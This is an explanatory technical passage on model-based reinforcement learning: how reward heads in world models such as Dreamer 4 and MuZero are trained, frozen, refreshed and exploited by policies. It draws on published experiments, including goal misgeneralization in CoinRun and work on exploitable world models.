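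The stop-gradient probably helped for two reasons. The mask decoder learns from the same faulty masks whose errors it is supposed to catch, so its gradient could carry those errors into the latent state. The image loss also already trains the latent state to represent the robot, so the mask decoder's gradient adds little.

The mask result is usually less relevant to a reward head, because the environment's reward is by definition the correct target and may depend on a detail that the image loss neglects. It is more relevant where the reward labels are unreliable, for example if people assign them by watching recordings of a robot and sometimes press the wrong button. A stop-gradient would then confine those mistakes to the head. However, Kim and colleagues' evidence is again a score, and it is for a head that predicts something other than reward.

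### Making the choice for a particular agent

Stopping the gradient makes most sense when the builder expects to replace or edit the head. Suppose the warehouse starts to reward the robot for leaving parcels on tiles with a certain pattern. A new head could not learn to predict this reward from a latent state that recorded the lamp instead of the tiles. A latent state trained without reward gradients would contain the tiles.

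The second latent state contains what the image loss favours, so it suits rewards that depend on large or frequent features, but not every reward. If the reward had changed in the other direction, from tiles to lamps, the new head would have failed.

A stop-gradient also makes the effects of a reward edit easier to trace. If the builder changes the stored rewards and continues training, the new labels directly change only the reward head. Without the stop-gradient, they also change the latent state that the actor and critic take as input, so a change in behaviour could come from the head or from the latent state. None of the experiments above changed the reward and trained a replacement head, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

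If the head is permanent, the decision depends on whether the latent state already contains the information needed to predict reward. A builder can check this without training a second world model. With a world model trained using the stop-gradient, the builder can train a separate network to predict the same rewards directly from recent observations and actions, then compare its errors with the head's on held-out replay data. Measuring errors on the rare rewards separately keeps the many zeros from hiding a difference.

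If the separate network is clearly more accurate than the head, the latent state probably lacks something that the observations contain, and it makes sense to let the reward gradient train the world model and perhaps raise η. If the two are equally accurate, the stop-gradient is barely reducing the head's accuracy on that kind of data. The separate network can't simply replace the head in an agent like Dreamer, because it needs images as input and imagined rollouts contain none.

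## Training the parts in separate phases

A stop-gradient separates the parts of an agent within one update. A builder can also train them in separate phases, by training one part and freezing it before training the parts that depend on it. Parts trained later can adapt to mistakes in the frozen parts but can't change those parts.

### Dreamer 4's three phases

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it act in the game during training.

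The first phase uses no rewards. A network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames and then stays fixed. A transformer, a larger network in which each input position can draw information from others, learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.

In the second phase, the transformer gains a policy head and a reward head. The policy head learns to copy the human players. The reward head learns to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log, which Hafner and colleagues derived from events in the recordings. Both losses also change the transformer, so training continues to use the video loss to preserve what the transformer can already do. The agent has no critic yet, so no critic loss can affect the latent state.

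The third phase adds a critic and trains both the critic and the policy head on imagined rollouts. The transformer and the reward head stay fixed, and the reward head supplies every reward. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of itself made at the end of the second phase.

Before the third phase, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of 1,000 test episodes and never found a diamond. Afterwards, it made the pickaxe in 29.0% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The frozen head was therefore good enough to train a better policy, but Hafner and colleagues don't report its accuracy, and some errors wouldn't affect these scores. The policy's loss depends only on whether an outcome was better or worse than the critic's estimate, not by how much. For example, if the head predicted every reward at ten times its true size, the critic's values would also become ten times as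 large, and the policy would learn the same behaviour.

The choice of training data could also bias the head. From the second phase on, half of the training sequences are chosen to show the player completing a task. Hafner and colleagues apply the video loss only to the other half, so that the predicted videos don't show success too often, but they describe no such restriction for the reward loss. Suppose one sequence in ten normally contains a reward and the head can't distinguish those sequences from the rest. With the extra successes, 55% of its training sequences contain a reward, so it would learn to predict 0.55 instead of 0.1. The extra successes don't cause this bias if the head can recognise success from the latent state.

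### What the one-way attention protects

In Dreamer 4, the policy and reward heads read from one-way positions like those in Hansen and Wang's model. These positions, called agent tokens, receive a code for the current task. The positions that predict frames don't have access to that code.

A video model with access to the task could use it to guess the outcome. Suppose the recorded delivery robots nearly always succeeded when their task was to shelve a parcel. The model could then predict a parcel on the shelf even when the imagined actions drove the robot into a wall. The reward head would predict the right reward for the imagined scene, but the actions would never produce that scene.

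As in Hansen and Wang's model, the restriction doesn't block gradients, so in the second phase the reward loss still changes the parameters that predict video. The policy and critic losses can't change them in the third phase, because the transformer is frozen.

Hafner and colleagues note that training the whole transformer in the third phase gives small additional benefits but takes more compute. They say the dynamics, policy-prior and reward losses must then continue "to preserve their functions", but they report no experiment that trains the transformer without those losses and measures whether the reward head drifts. Even if the reward loss continues, it can correct the head only in situations that the recordings contain.

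### Fitting the head to a finished world model

Dreamer 4's reward loss helps train its world model during the second phase. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) separate the phases more strictly for most of their agents. They train the world model without rewards, freeze it, and then fit the heads. As with a stop-gradient, the reward loss can't change the world model. Freezing the model also keeps the latent representation fixed while the reward head learns.

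Their encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network, so the original image can be recovered from its latent state. It can't discard a small detail like the lamp on the warehouse shelf. However, the heads take their input from the hidden layers of a second network, which predicts the next latent state and can still lose the detail.

A test of this order used Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. One head predicts the reward and another predicts whether the bird dies. After 3,000 updates to the heads, a planner that used both reached the 100-pipe limit in all ten test games. Planners using two comparison world models, with heads fitted in the same way, never cleared more than one pipe.

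We can learn little about the reward head from the perfect score. The planner adds a fixed bonus of 1 for every step the bird survives and limits the predicted reward to between 0 and 1, so the predicted penalty of −1 for a collision has no effect. A planner that used the death predictions without the reward head might do just as well.

One collision gives more direct evidence about frozen heads, though for predicting death rather than reward. The table compares the heads' predictions from the real frame just before impact with those after six imagined steps under the same actions.

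| World model | Probability of death from the real frame | Probability after six imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Comparison model with an invertible encoder | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Comparison model with an ordinary encoder | 1.00 | 0.05 |

All three heads would have passed a test that used only real frames. The second model failed despite its invertible encoder because its imagined states no longer contained the signs of a collision. This is a single example, and Li and colleagues trained each comparison model once without tuning it.

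In Atari Boxing, they measured the agent's score and the reward head's loss on held-out real episodes. They also fitted reward heads to two other world models, LeWM and SMWM, each with clean and with noisy images. The table shows one training run of each.

| World model | Held-out reward loss | Score before imagined training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.0242 | 7.7 | 86.5 |
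| LeWM, noisy images | 0.0260 | 6.6 | −45.4 |
| SMWM, noisy images | 0.0266 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| SMWM, clean images | 0.0268 | 16.8 | 54.6 |
| LeWM, clean images | 0.0285 | 7.5 | −54.8 |

The agent with the second most accurate reward head ended up losing badly. The differences in reward loss are small, and the loss measures the head's accuracy on real episodes, while the policy learned from imagined ones. Freezing the world model kept the heads from drifting, but it couldn't make them accurate on the states the world model would imagine.

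Training in separate phases lets the builder inspect the head before anything learns from it. In Boxing, Li and colleagues rejected versions of the heads that were poor at predicting the end of a game, chose the remaining version with the lowest reward loss, and checked its end-of-game predictions on 35 other episodes. They trained the policy only after this check. If an agent trains all its parts at once, the actor has already learned from many earlier versions of the head by the time anyone tests the final one.

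### Training the planner before the reward

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* reverses the order, training the planner first and the reward last. Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some demonstrators planned well, some had biases such as short-sightedness, and some also made random mistakes. The task was to recover the rewards from the demonstrators' behaviour, and a value iteration network served as the planner.

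An inferred reward's score is the share of the maximum true reward that the best plan under it would earn. This measure is closer to fidelity than an ordinary score, because the learned planner can't compensate for errors in the reward. But two different rewards that lead to the same routes would score equally. The table shows the average score over 12 demonstrators, and how accurately the learned planner and reward together predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids.

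| Training order | True reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Planner on known rewards, then the reward | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Planner on simulated optimal behaviour, then the reward | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| The same start, then planner and reward together | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Planner and reward together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Training the planner and the reward together from scratch gave the best predictions of behaviour but an almost useless reward. Errors in the planner and the reward can cancel out, just as a reward map and the filters applied to it can both have the wrong sign. Shah and colleagues list exactly 2.6% for every demonstrator, which is odd enough to cast some doubt on the figure. However, alternating between the two parts from scratch gave −3.9%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the 2.6% figure.

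The known rewards fixed the meaning of the planner's reward input before anything else could change it. When rewards are observed, a builder could do the same by training a planner on the true rewards and only later replacing them with the reward head's predictions.

Freezing the planner helps only if the planner is accurate. For the demonstrator that made random mistakes but had no other bias, a frozen planner that assumed optimal behaviour led to a reward that scored 8.5%, because the inferred reward had to account for mistakes unrelated to reward. Training the planner and reward together from that starting point raised the score to 91.3%. Even for the optimal demonstrator, the planner trained on known rewards scored 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for a nearly exact planning calculation, so imperfections in a frozen planner can distort the reward.

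The question of training order also arises for robot teams when one part of the system predicts a map. *D2CoPlan* (2022) describes a planner that helps a team of robots cover targets. Gradients can pass through the planner, so a builder can train it together with a network that predicts the coverage map. The paper reports that this combination performs better than classical methods. Sharma (2024), in *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception Through Environment Prediction*, likewise calls differentiable design "instrumental" for learning directly from the task. Better coverage raises the task score, but it does not show that the predicted map is accurate, because an inaccurate map may still suit the planner.

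### The closest measured parallel

Researchers have studied training order more directly in concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict named properties, called concepts, and then use only those predictions to choose a label. For example, a bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape before predicting the species. Like a reward head, a concept predictor has an output with an intended meaning, and other parts depend on that output.

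Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two parts. Each has a rough equivalent in an agent.

| Training | In the classifier | In an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The label predictor learns from the true concepts | The actor and critic learn from replayed environment rewards, and the head trains separately |
| Sequential | The concept predictor trains first, and the label predictor learns from its outputs | The head trains first, and the actor and critic learn from its predictions |
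| Joint | Both parts train on a weighted sum of their losses | The loss on the plan or the return also changes the head |

In joint training, a weight λ multiplies the concept loss, as η multiplies the reward loss. Koh and colleagues point out that λ near zero gives an ordinary classifier with no concept supervision, while a very large λ approaches sequential training. Joint training can reduce label error, but the gain depends on the task. On one task, joint training had a label error of 0.199, compared with 0.240 for independent and 0.243 for sequential training. On another, joint and sequential training both had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.435 for independent training.

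The gain can come with a loss of meaning in the concepts. Suppose the classifier gives a 0.93 probability of red wings for one species and 0.97 for another. The label predictor can learn to tell the species apart by this difference, even though both have red wings. Researchers call this leakage, because the concept's output contains information unrelated to the concept.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to the use of probabilities in place of yes-or-no concepts. It cites earlier work that found leakage in joint training and later in sequential training. Freezing the concept predictor before training the label predictor is therefore only a partial defence. The label predictor can still exploit accidental differences in the concept outputs, although it can't add new ones. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*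 (2024) explains that joint training can add them, because the label loss shapes the probabilities until they no longer represent the concept predictor's confidence.

An ordinary accuracy check can miss this, since 0.93 and 0.97 both count as correct predictions of red wings. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) reports comparable concept errors for joint and sequential training, but more robust concepts for sequential training. However, *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* associates joint training with lower concept accuracy. In either case, low concept error would not rule out leakage.

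To prevent leakage, *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) trains the two parts independently and rounds each concept's probability to yes or no. The label predictor then never receives the small differences between probabilities.

### Whether corrections work

A person using a concept model can correct a wrong concept and rerun the label predictor. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists the unpredictable effects of such corrections, along with leakage, among the five main limitations of supervised concept models. The problem affects some methods more than others, but *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) tested several ways of correcting concepts and found qualitatively similar results for independent and joint training.

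The closest evidence to the reward-head case comes from *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which puts concept bottlenecks inside reinforcement-learning agents that cook together. Agents trained jointly and agents trained sequentially with a stop-gradient earned comparable reward. Intervening on the jointly trained agents' concepts lowered performance very slightly, which the paper interprets as a sign of some leakage. These results come from a single simple environment.

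In the earlier one-step planner, correcting the reward head can make the planner's total less accurate. For the delivery robot's left turn, the true reward is 0 and the true total is 2.7, but the critic's estimate of the later value is 4 instead of 3. The table shows the planner's total before and after correcting the head's output to 0.

| How the head trained | Head's output | Total before correction | Total after correction |
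|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly, η = 0 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Jointly, η = 1 | −0.45 | 3.15 | 3.6 |
| On the reward loss alone | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

After joint training, the head's output compensates for the critic's mistake, and correcting the head removes that compensation. If the head trains alone and then stays frozen, the total starts out worse, but the critic's mistake can no longer affect the head. Further training on the total would move the critic's output from 4 to 3.

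The parallel with concept models is limited because they choose labels using only the concepts, whereas an agent's actor and critic read the latent state directly. The actor and critic therefore have less need to send information through the reward head, but correcting the reward head may not change what they do. Rounding works for yes-or-no concepts and could work for a reward that is always 0 or 1, but it would lose information about a reward that varies continuously. Concept models also work with a fixed set of images, while an agent's behaviour changes which situations it encounters.

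### The cost of freezing

A frozen part keeps what it learned even when that is no longer right. In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this for a world model. They trained a robot's policy inside a model that predicts video, starting from successful and failed attempts by the real robot. As the policy changed, they kept updating the world model with the robot's new attempts. For comparison, they trained policies with the world model frozen after its initial training.

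| Measure | Frozen world model | Updated world model |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes that hit the target block | 78.67% | 89.33% |
| Successful block extractions | 64.67% | 69.33% |
| Blocks extracted in a row | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Successful ball tosses | 26.67% | 40.00% |

The difference in successful extractions is only 7 out of 150 attempts, which could be due to chance. The other measures differ more. In ball tossing, the policy started at 25.56%, so eight hours of training with a frozen world model raised that by about one percentage point.

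Luo and colleagues also compared predicted and real video from 64 attempts at a tabletop curling game. The average pixel error was 19.52 for the frozen model and 12.96 for the updated one. The difference overstates the benefit for new situations, because the updated model had trained on those attempts and the frozen one hadn't.

These results concern a frozen world model, not a frozen reward head. In Rollback, a separate network evaluates success from the finished video. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it for each task beforehand, and the training loop they describe updates only the policy and the world model. Keeping this network fixed is fairly safe, since a video of a fallen block looks much the same after the world model improves. Freezing a reward head that reads latent states is riskier, because updating the world model can change those states.

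A frozen reward head can also become outdated while the world model stays fixed. If the warehouse stops giving reward for parcels on one shelf, the head will keep predicting a reward of 1 there. It may also be wrong once the robot starts visiting places missing from the head's training data, such as the loading dock.

Testing the head on its original held-out data can't reveal either problem, because the frozen head and world model will make the same predictions every time. Only new experience from the environment can show that the head is out of date, and an agent trained only on recordings, like Dreamer 4, gets none until deployment.

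### A schedule for refreshing the head

No published experiment compares refresh schedules for a reward head, so the order below is based on practices from the work above and on which parts depend on which.

1. Test the head on each new batch of real experience before adding that batch to the replay data. Record how many rewards it detects and how many false alarms it gives.
2. If the head has become less accurate, check whether the rewards or the situations have changed. If the same situation now earns a different reward, relabel or remove the old examples, because otherwise the head will learn an average of the two. If the situations are new, keep the old examples and add the new ones.
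3. Retrain the head while the world model stays frozen. This can be cheap, as in Flappy Bird, where Li and colleagues used 3,000 updates.
4. If the head still fails on held-out new data, update the world model with the video and reward losses running together, then refit the head to the new latent states. Luo and colleagues used 500 steps for each world-model update, compared with 12,500 for the initial training.
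5. Retrain the critic and then the actor using the new head, since the critic's values still include the old rewards.
6. Release the new parts together and discard any stored latent states. Luo and colleagues keep each search on one version of the policy and world model until it finishes, so that every branch remains comparable.

The number of rewarded steps is a better guide to when to test than the time since the last refresh. Suppose the head used to detect 90% of rewards. If it detects only 7 of the next 10, the drop may be due to chance, since an unchanged head would do that badly about 7% of the time. If it detects only 35 of the next 50, the head has very likely changed, since an unchanged head would do that badly less than one time in a thousand. In an environment that rewards one step in 1,000, collecting those 50 examples takes about 50,000 steps.

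## Limiting errors where the policy leaves the training data

Refreshing the reward head corrects it after the agent has met new situations in the real environment. The policy reaches such situations earlier, during planning and imagined training, when the head's prediction is the only reward available.

### Why a stronger reward loss doesn't help

The reward loss corrects predictions only for situations in the replay data. Suppose the delivery robot's reward head reads two features of the latent state, multiplies each by its own parameter and adds the results. One feature is 1 when the robot shelves a parcel, and the other is 1 when it stands in the loading dock. If the replay data contain no visits to the dock, the dock feature is always 0 during training, so the gradient for its parameter is also 0. If that parameter started at 0.7, it stays there, and the head predicts a reward of 0.7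 for every step in the dock. Raising η from 1 to 100 doesn't help, because the gradient is still 0. A stop-gradient doesn't help either, because no other loss caused the error.

A real network shares parameters between situations, so its prediction for the dock depends on which places in the training data the dock resembles. The prediction may be good, but the loss doesn't measure its error.

This matters because the policy can be drawn to the dock. A policy that maximises predicted reward favours overestimates, as in the earlier example of twenty equally good sequences. The table shows the average size of this effect if every sequence really earns 1 and the head's errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. These figures are illustrative, not published results.

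| Sequences compared | Predicted reward of the best one | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 512 | 1.61 | 1 |

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) count 9,216 evaluations of the world model for each action that TD-MPC2's usual planner chooses, based on 512 sequences, six rounds of refinement and three imagined steps. Their own planner takes five sequences from the actor, improves each by gradient ascent on the predicted return, and needs only 15 evaluations. Comparing fewer sequences gives the planner fewer chances to pick one whose return is overestimated, but gradient ascent can also lead to such a sequence. In some environments, a longer horizon or more rounds of refinement lowered the score, which Spieler and Behnke suggest may be due to an inaccurate model.

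An actor trained on imagined rollouts finds the reward head's overestimates more gradually, over many updates. This can happen even when a stop-gradient keeps the actor's loss from inflating the head's predictions, because the head already has errors that the actor can find.

### A wrong head and a wrong imagined state

Suppose the robot imagines pushing a parcel onto a shelf that is too high, and the agent predicts a reward of 1 where the environment would give 0. If the world model correctly predicted a parcel on the floor, the reward head made the error, and more reward labels for parcels on the floor would fix it. If the world model instead predicted a parcel on the shelf, the head's prediction is correct for the latent state it received. The extra labels would not help then, because the head never receives a latent state with a parcel on the floor. The heads fitted to two frozen world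 models for Flappy Bird failed in the second way when they detected a collision in the real frame but not in the imagined one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies what can go wrong when the reward function is perfect and only the predicted transitions are wrong. Write J(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π would earn under the real transitions, and Ĵ(π) for the total under the model's transitions. The model is exploitable if two policies exist for which

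J(π₁) > J(π₂) and Ĵ(π₂) > Ĵ(π₁)

The model assigns a higher value to the worse policy. For example, the delivery robot can carry a parcel around the building and shelve it on the fifth step, which is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.66 with a discount factor of 0.9. It can also try a doorway that is too narrow, which is worth 0. If the model predicts that the robot fits through and shelves the parcel on the second step, it assigns the doorway a value of 0.9. The robot then chooses the doorway and gets stuck, even though its reward head predicts the correct reward in every situation.

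The paper proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies, such as a policy and every small variation of it. If some small change to a policy raises J but lowers Ĵ, the model ranks the worse of two neighbouring policies higher. Avoiding this everywhere requires J and Ĵ to rise in the same directions at every policy, so they rank all policies identically. A model therefore either ranks every policy correctly, values them all equally, or is exploitable.

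Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Earlier work on reward functions showed that, for a finite list of policies, there is nearly always an imperfect reward that never reverses the ranking of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the same guarantee doesn't hold for transitions.

These results assume finitely many states and actions. They count any reversal, however small the difference in reward, and don't show that training will find one. A relaxed version is more useful to builders. It tolerates small reversals and gives a planning horizon short enough to avoid larger ones.

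The paper also shows that whenever wrong transitions make the agent prefer the worse of two policies, some wrong reward function would produce the same preference under the real transitions. An auditor therefore can't tell from the agent's preference alone whether the reward head or the world model is at fault.

### How these errors limit MuZero

The most detailed measurements come from He and colleagues, whose MuZero agents predicted total reward less accurately for longer and less likely action sequences. They measured this in deterministic environments, starting from states that the agent's own policy visits. The longest sequences had 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths the agents trained on. The error therefore didn't grow only because the model was predicting further ahead than it had been trained to.

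To test unusual behaviour, He and colleagues evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, then ranked the sequences by how likely the policy was to choose them. Unlikely sequences tended to have larger errors, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. They suggest that the policy had become more deterministic by then. If so, its recent data would also contain fewer alternatives for the model to learn from.

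Sequences that no sensible policy would choose may not matter much, so the study also tested policies saved at different points in the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will earn more reward. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

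Their search experiments without the critic show the consequences. Without the actor's preferences, search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some degree in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search in the true environment. With the actor's preferences, search improved on the actor alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than it did in the true environment, and it never beat the actor in Breakout.

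In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, a wrong reward total could mean that the predicted latent state didn't represent the fall or that the reward head didn't detect it.

### Separate bounds for the two errors

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the two sources of error mathematically. They bound the difference between the total reward a policy earns in the real environment and the total it earns in the learned one:

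difference ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C × ε_dyn

where C = γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew is the largest error of the reward head in any situation, and ε_dyn is the largest error in any predicted next state. L_r, L_f and L_π limit how sharply the reward, the transitions and the policy, respectively, can change when their inputs change slightly.

With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1, L_f = 0.8 and L_π = 0.2, the reward error has a coefficient of 10 and the transition error has one of about 79. A reward error of 0.01 can change the total by at most 0.1, while a transition error of 0.01 can change it by about 0.8. The transition error has the larger coefficient because a wrong state leads to further wrong states, each with its own wrong reward.

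The bound depends on the largest error anywhere, which can't be determined from replay data. If the head is within 0.01 of the true reward throughout the warehouse but off by 0.7 in the loading dock, ε_rew is 0.7 and the bound's reward term alone is 7.

The assumptions also exclude many tasks. The transitions must be deterministic, and γL_f(1 + L_π) must be below 1. Roughly, the effects of small differences between states can't grow faster than discounting shrinks them. The reward can't jump either. The delivery robot's reward goes from 0 to 1 when the parcel reaches the shelf, so no finite L_r exists and the bound gives no guarantee.

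Timor and colleagues checked the inequality on 525 simulated problems. It held in every case, but the median bound was about 65 times larger than the actual difference. The bound can help a builder see why transition errors are harmful, but it is usually too loose to predict how much reward an agent will lose.

They also measured how quickly each error falls with more data, in a synthetic environment whose rewards and transitions came from fixed random networks. Ten times as much data cut the reward error by a factor of about nine, but the transition error by only about 22%. They see this as consistent with the reward being a single number and the next state being many numbers. Both errors were averages on held-out data from the same environment, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar situations. It may also be too optimistic for tasks such as shelving parcels, where nearly every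 reward in the data is zero.

More imagined rollouts can't compensate for an error in the head. Timor and colleagues prove that random reward noise, independent at each step and zero on average, leaves Reinforce's average gradient correct, and that extra rollouts reduce the remaining variation. But the head predicts 0.7 on every visit to the dock, so its error there adds a gradient that stays the same however many rollouts the builder averages. The exception is an error that is equal everywhere, which doesn't change the gradient in episodes of fixed length because every policy collects the same extra amount.

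### When two cues always occur together

A head can also be wrong in situations that look familiar. Suppose an agent learns a platform game in which touching a coin earns a reward, and the coin is always at the end of the level. A head that predicts reward for touching the coin and a head that predicts reward for reaching the end both have a reward loss of zero. Increasing η can't separate them, and neither can testing on new levels unless the coin is somewhere other than the end.

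Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran this experiment with the game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used these skills to pursue the wrong goal.

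That agent had an actor and a critic but no reward head, so the experiment doesn't show what a head would have predicted. But it shows that an accurate head isn't enough, because the agent learned from the game's own rewards and still learned to run to the end. An agent trained in imagination on a perfect head could do the same if the coin never moved in its imagined levels.

Another of their experiments suggests that the head and the actor can go wrong separately. An agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. In training, keys were scarce compared with chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent kept collecting more than it could use. A reward head would probably have avoided this mistake, because the agent picks up a key and opens a chest at different steps, and the data show zero reward for the key. With the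 coin, both cues occur at the same step, so the data can't correct the head.

A direct test would be to train an agent with a reward head in CoinRun, move the coin, and record the head's predictions and the agent's behaviour. If the head predicted reward for the coin while the agent ran to the end of the level, retraining the actor on levels with moved coins might be enough. If the head predicted reward for reaching the end, it would have to learn from those levels first.

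Even a few levels with the coin elsewhere would give a head that has learned to predict reward at the end of the level a higher reward loss than one that has learned to recognise the coin. If one level in 100 is like this, the first head makes an error of 1 in that level, either by missing the coin or by predicting a reward where there is none. Its average squared error is 0.01 per level, compared with 0 for the second head. This is a weak signal, like that of any rare reward, but a builder can strengthen it by sampling those levels more often.

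### Collecting the missing data

An agent tends to correct the head's overestimates just by acting in the real environment. If the head predicts a reward of 0.7 at the loading dock, the agent goes there, receives nothing, and adds that experience to the replay data. Underestimates can last much longer. If the head predicts zero for a coin in the middle of a level, the agent has no reason to touch the coin and may never collect the example that would correct the head.

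The source of new data therefore matters, as Hansen and Wang found when they adapted their world model to ten unfamiliar control tasks. They collected 50 attempts per task in several ways and trained both the encoder and the dynamics network on each set. A planner then chose actions using the resulting model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

| New data | Predicted video compared with repeating the last frame | Control score |
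|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 dB | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.66 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 dB | 0.228 |
| Seeking situations the model predicts badly | +3.00 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.02 dB | 0.390 |

Further training on data from an agent that took no action made the predicted video much better, but the control score was worse than with no new data. This may be because an agent that does nothing rarely earns a reward, so its data teaches the reward head to predict low rewards. Hansen and Wang don't report the head's accuracy, so this is a guess. They ran only three test episodes per task, so the smaller differences in score may be due to chance.

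One way to find situations that the model predicts badly is to decode each predicted latent state into an image, encode the image again and measure how much the latent state has changed. A large change suggests that the model has predicted something unlike its training data. This warning signal and two others each had an absolute correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the predicted video across 9,000 held-out sequences. The agent imagined several action sequences, carried out the one with the highest warning signal and stored the result.

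A builder may also be able to use existing data better by sampling tasks more evenly. In Hansen and Wang's dataset, the 20 largest tasks contained 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Sampling every task equally during further training improved predicted video by 0.88 dB without new data.

These methods cover more of what the world looks like, but the reward head's errors don't always come from gaps in that coverage. A level with the coin in the middle may look ordinary and produce no warning. In such cases, it helps to look for situations that resemble a success but earn no reward.

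In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu and colleagues did this for robot arms. In simulation they knew the exact position of each object, so they could shift the arm's target slightly to make it narrowly miss. They also kept the natural failures of trained policies. Their dataset had 35,000 clips from 23 simulated tasks. In recordings of successes alone, a gripper closing near a cup always leads to a reward, just as reaching the end of the level does in CoinRun. Near-misses show the gripper closing near the cup without a reward. In the same experiments, leaving them out made the generated outcomes much less accurate.

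A policy's mistakes change as it improves, so a fixed set of near-misses becomes less relevant. After each round of policy training, Liu and colleagues ran the new policy on the real robot, added its successes and near-misses to the data, and trained the world model and reward head further. On two real tasks, the success rate improved by 23.4% and 13.3% after the first round, and by a total of 36.7% and 26.6% after the second. These figures measure only the policy's performance, and a second round of policy training might have improved it even without further training of the world model.

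### Keeping the policy close to known behaviour

If a builder can't collect more data, a penalty can keep the policy near the behaviour in the existing data. Dreamer 4 uses one while its world model and reward head stay frozen. A common form subtracts β times the divergence between the new policy and a reference policy, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. For a single decision, the best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to

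reference probability × exp(predicted reward / β)

Suppose the recorded robots went to a shelf 99% of the time and to the loading dock 1% of the time, and that the head correctly predicts a reward of 1 for the shelf but wrongly predicts 5 for the dock.

| Penalty strength β | Probability of going to the dock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 3% |

A weak penalty hardly helps, because a large overestimate outweighs it. A strong penalty keeps the robot away from the dock, but it would do the same if the dock really did give a reward of 5, because the penalty depends on how unusual the behaviour is, not on whether the prediction is wrong.

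MuZero's actor has a similar effect when it guides the search. He and colleagues measured smaller prediction errors in guided search than in unguided search for Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. But guided search is also less likely to try much better policies.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

A more selective penalty applies only where the agent's predictions seem unreliable. One common method trains several copies of a predictor and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. TD-MPC2 has five critics, and Spieler and Behnke use them to compute

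u = average of the critics' estimates × their standard deviation

Their planner subtracts 0.01u at every imagined step, where u is the standard deviation of the critics' values multiplied by their average. Multiplying by the average lets the same coefficient work for tasks with large and small rewards. If five critics average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the penalty is 10. But the formula only works when the average is positive. If the average is −100, u is −1,000 and subtracting 0.01u adds 10 to the plan's score, which would steer the planner toward uncertain situations. Using the average's absolute value avoids this in environments that give mostly penalties.

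Spieler and Behnke got mixed results with the penalty. They tested it on agents trained with BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose actor learns to imitate the planner. Removing the penalty slightly lowered the score on three tasks, by less than the variation between runs, but raised the success rate on a button-pressing task from 67% to 100%. Adding it to TD-MPC2's usual planner lowered performance in all three groups of tasks. It appeared more useful when their gradient-based planner also collected the training data.

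They attribute the small benefit to BMPC's smaller value errors. This is some evidence that predictions used in planning aren't always badly wrong, at least when a good actor supplies the candidate plans. But both this evidence and the penalty concern the critics, and five critics can give similar values for a situation where the single reward head is wrong.

Training several reward heads would address this more directly, but it wouldn't solve the coin problem. If all of them learned from levels with the coin at the end, they might all predict reward for reaching the end and not disagree.

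Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduce the reward when the predicted video looks unreliable. They train a separate network to give each short clip a score H between 0 (reliable) and 1 (unreliable), then use

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) × predicted reward

With H = 0.6, a predicted reward of 1 becomes 0.82 if α is 0.3 and 0.4 if α is 1. A predicted penalty of −1 would also shrink, to −0.4 if α is 1, making an unreliable plan look safer.

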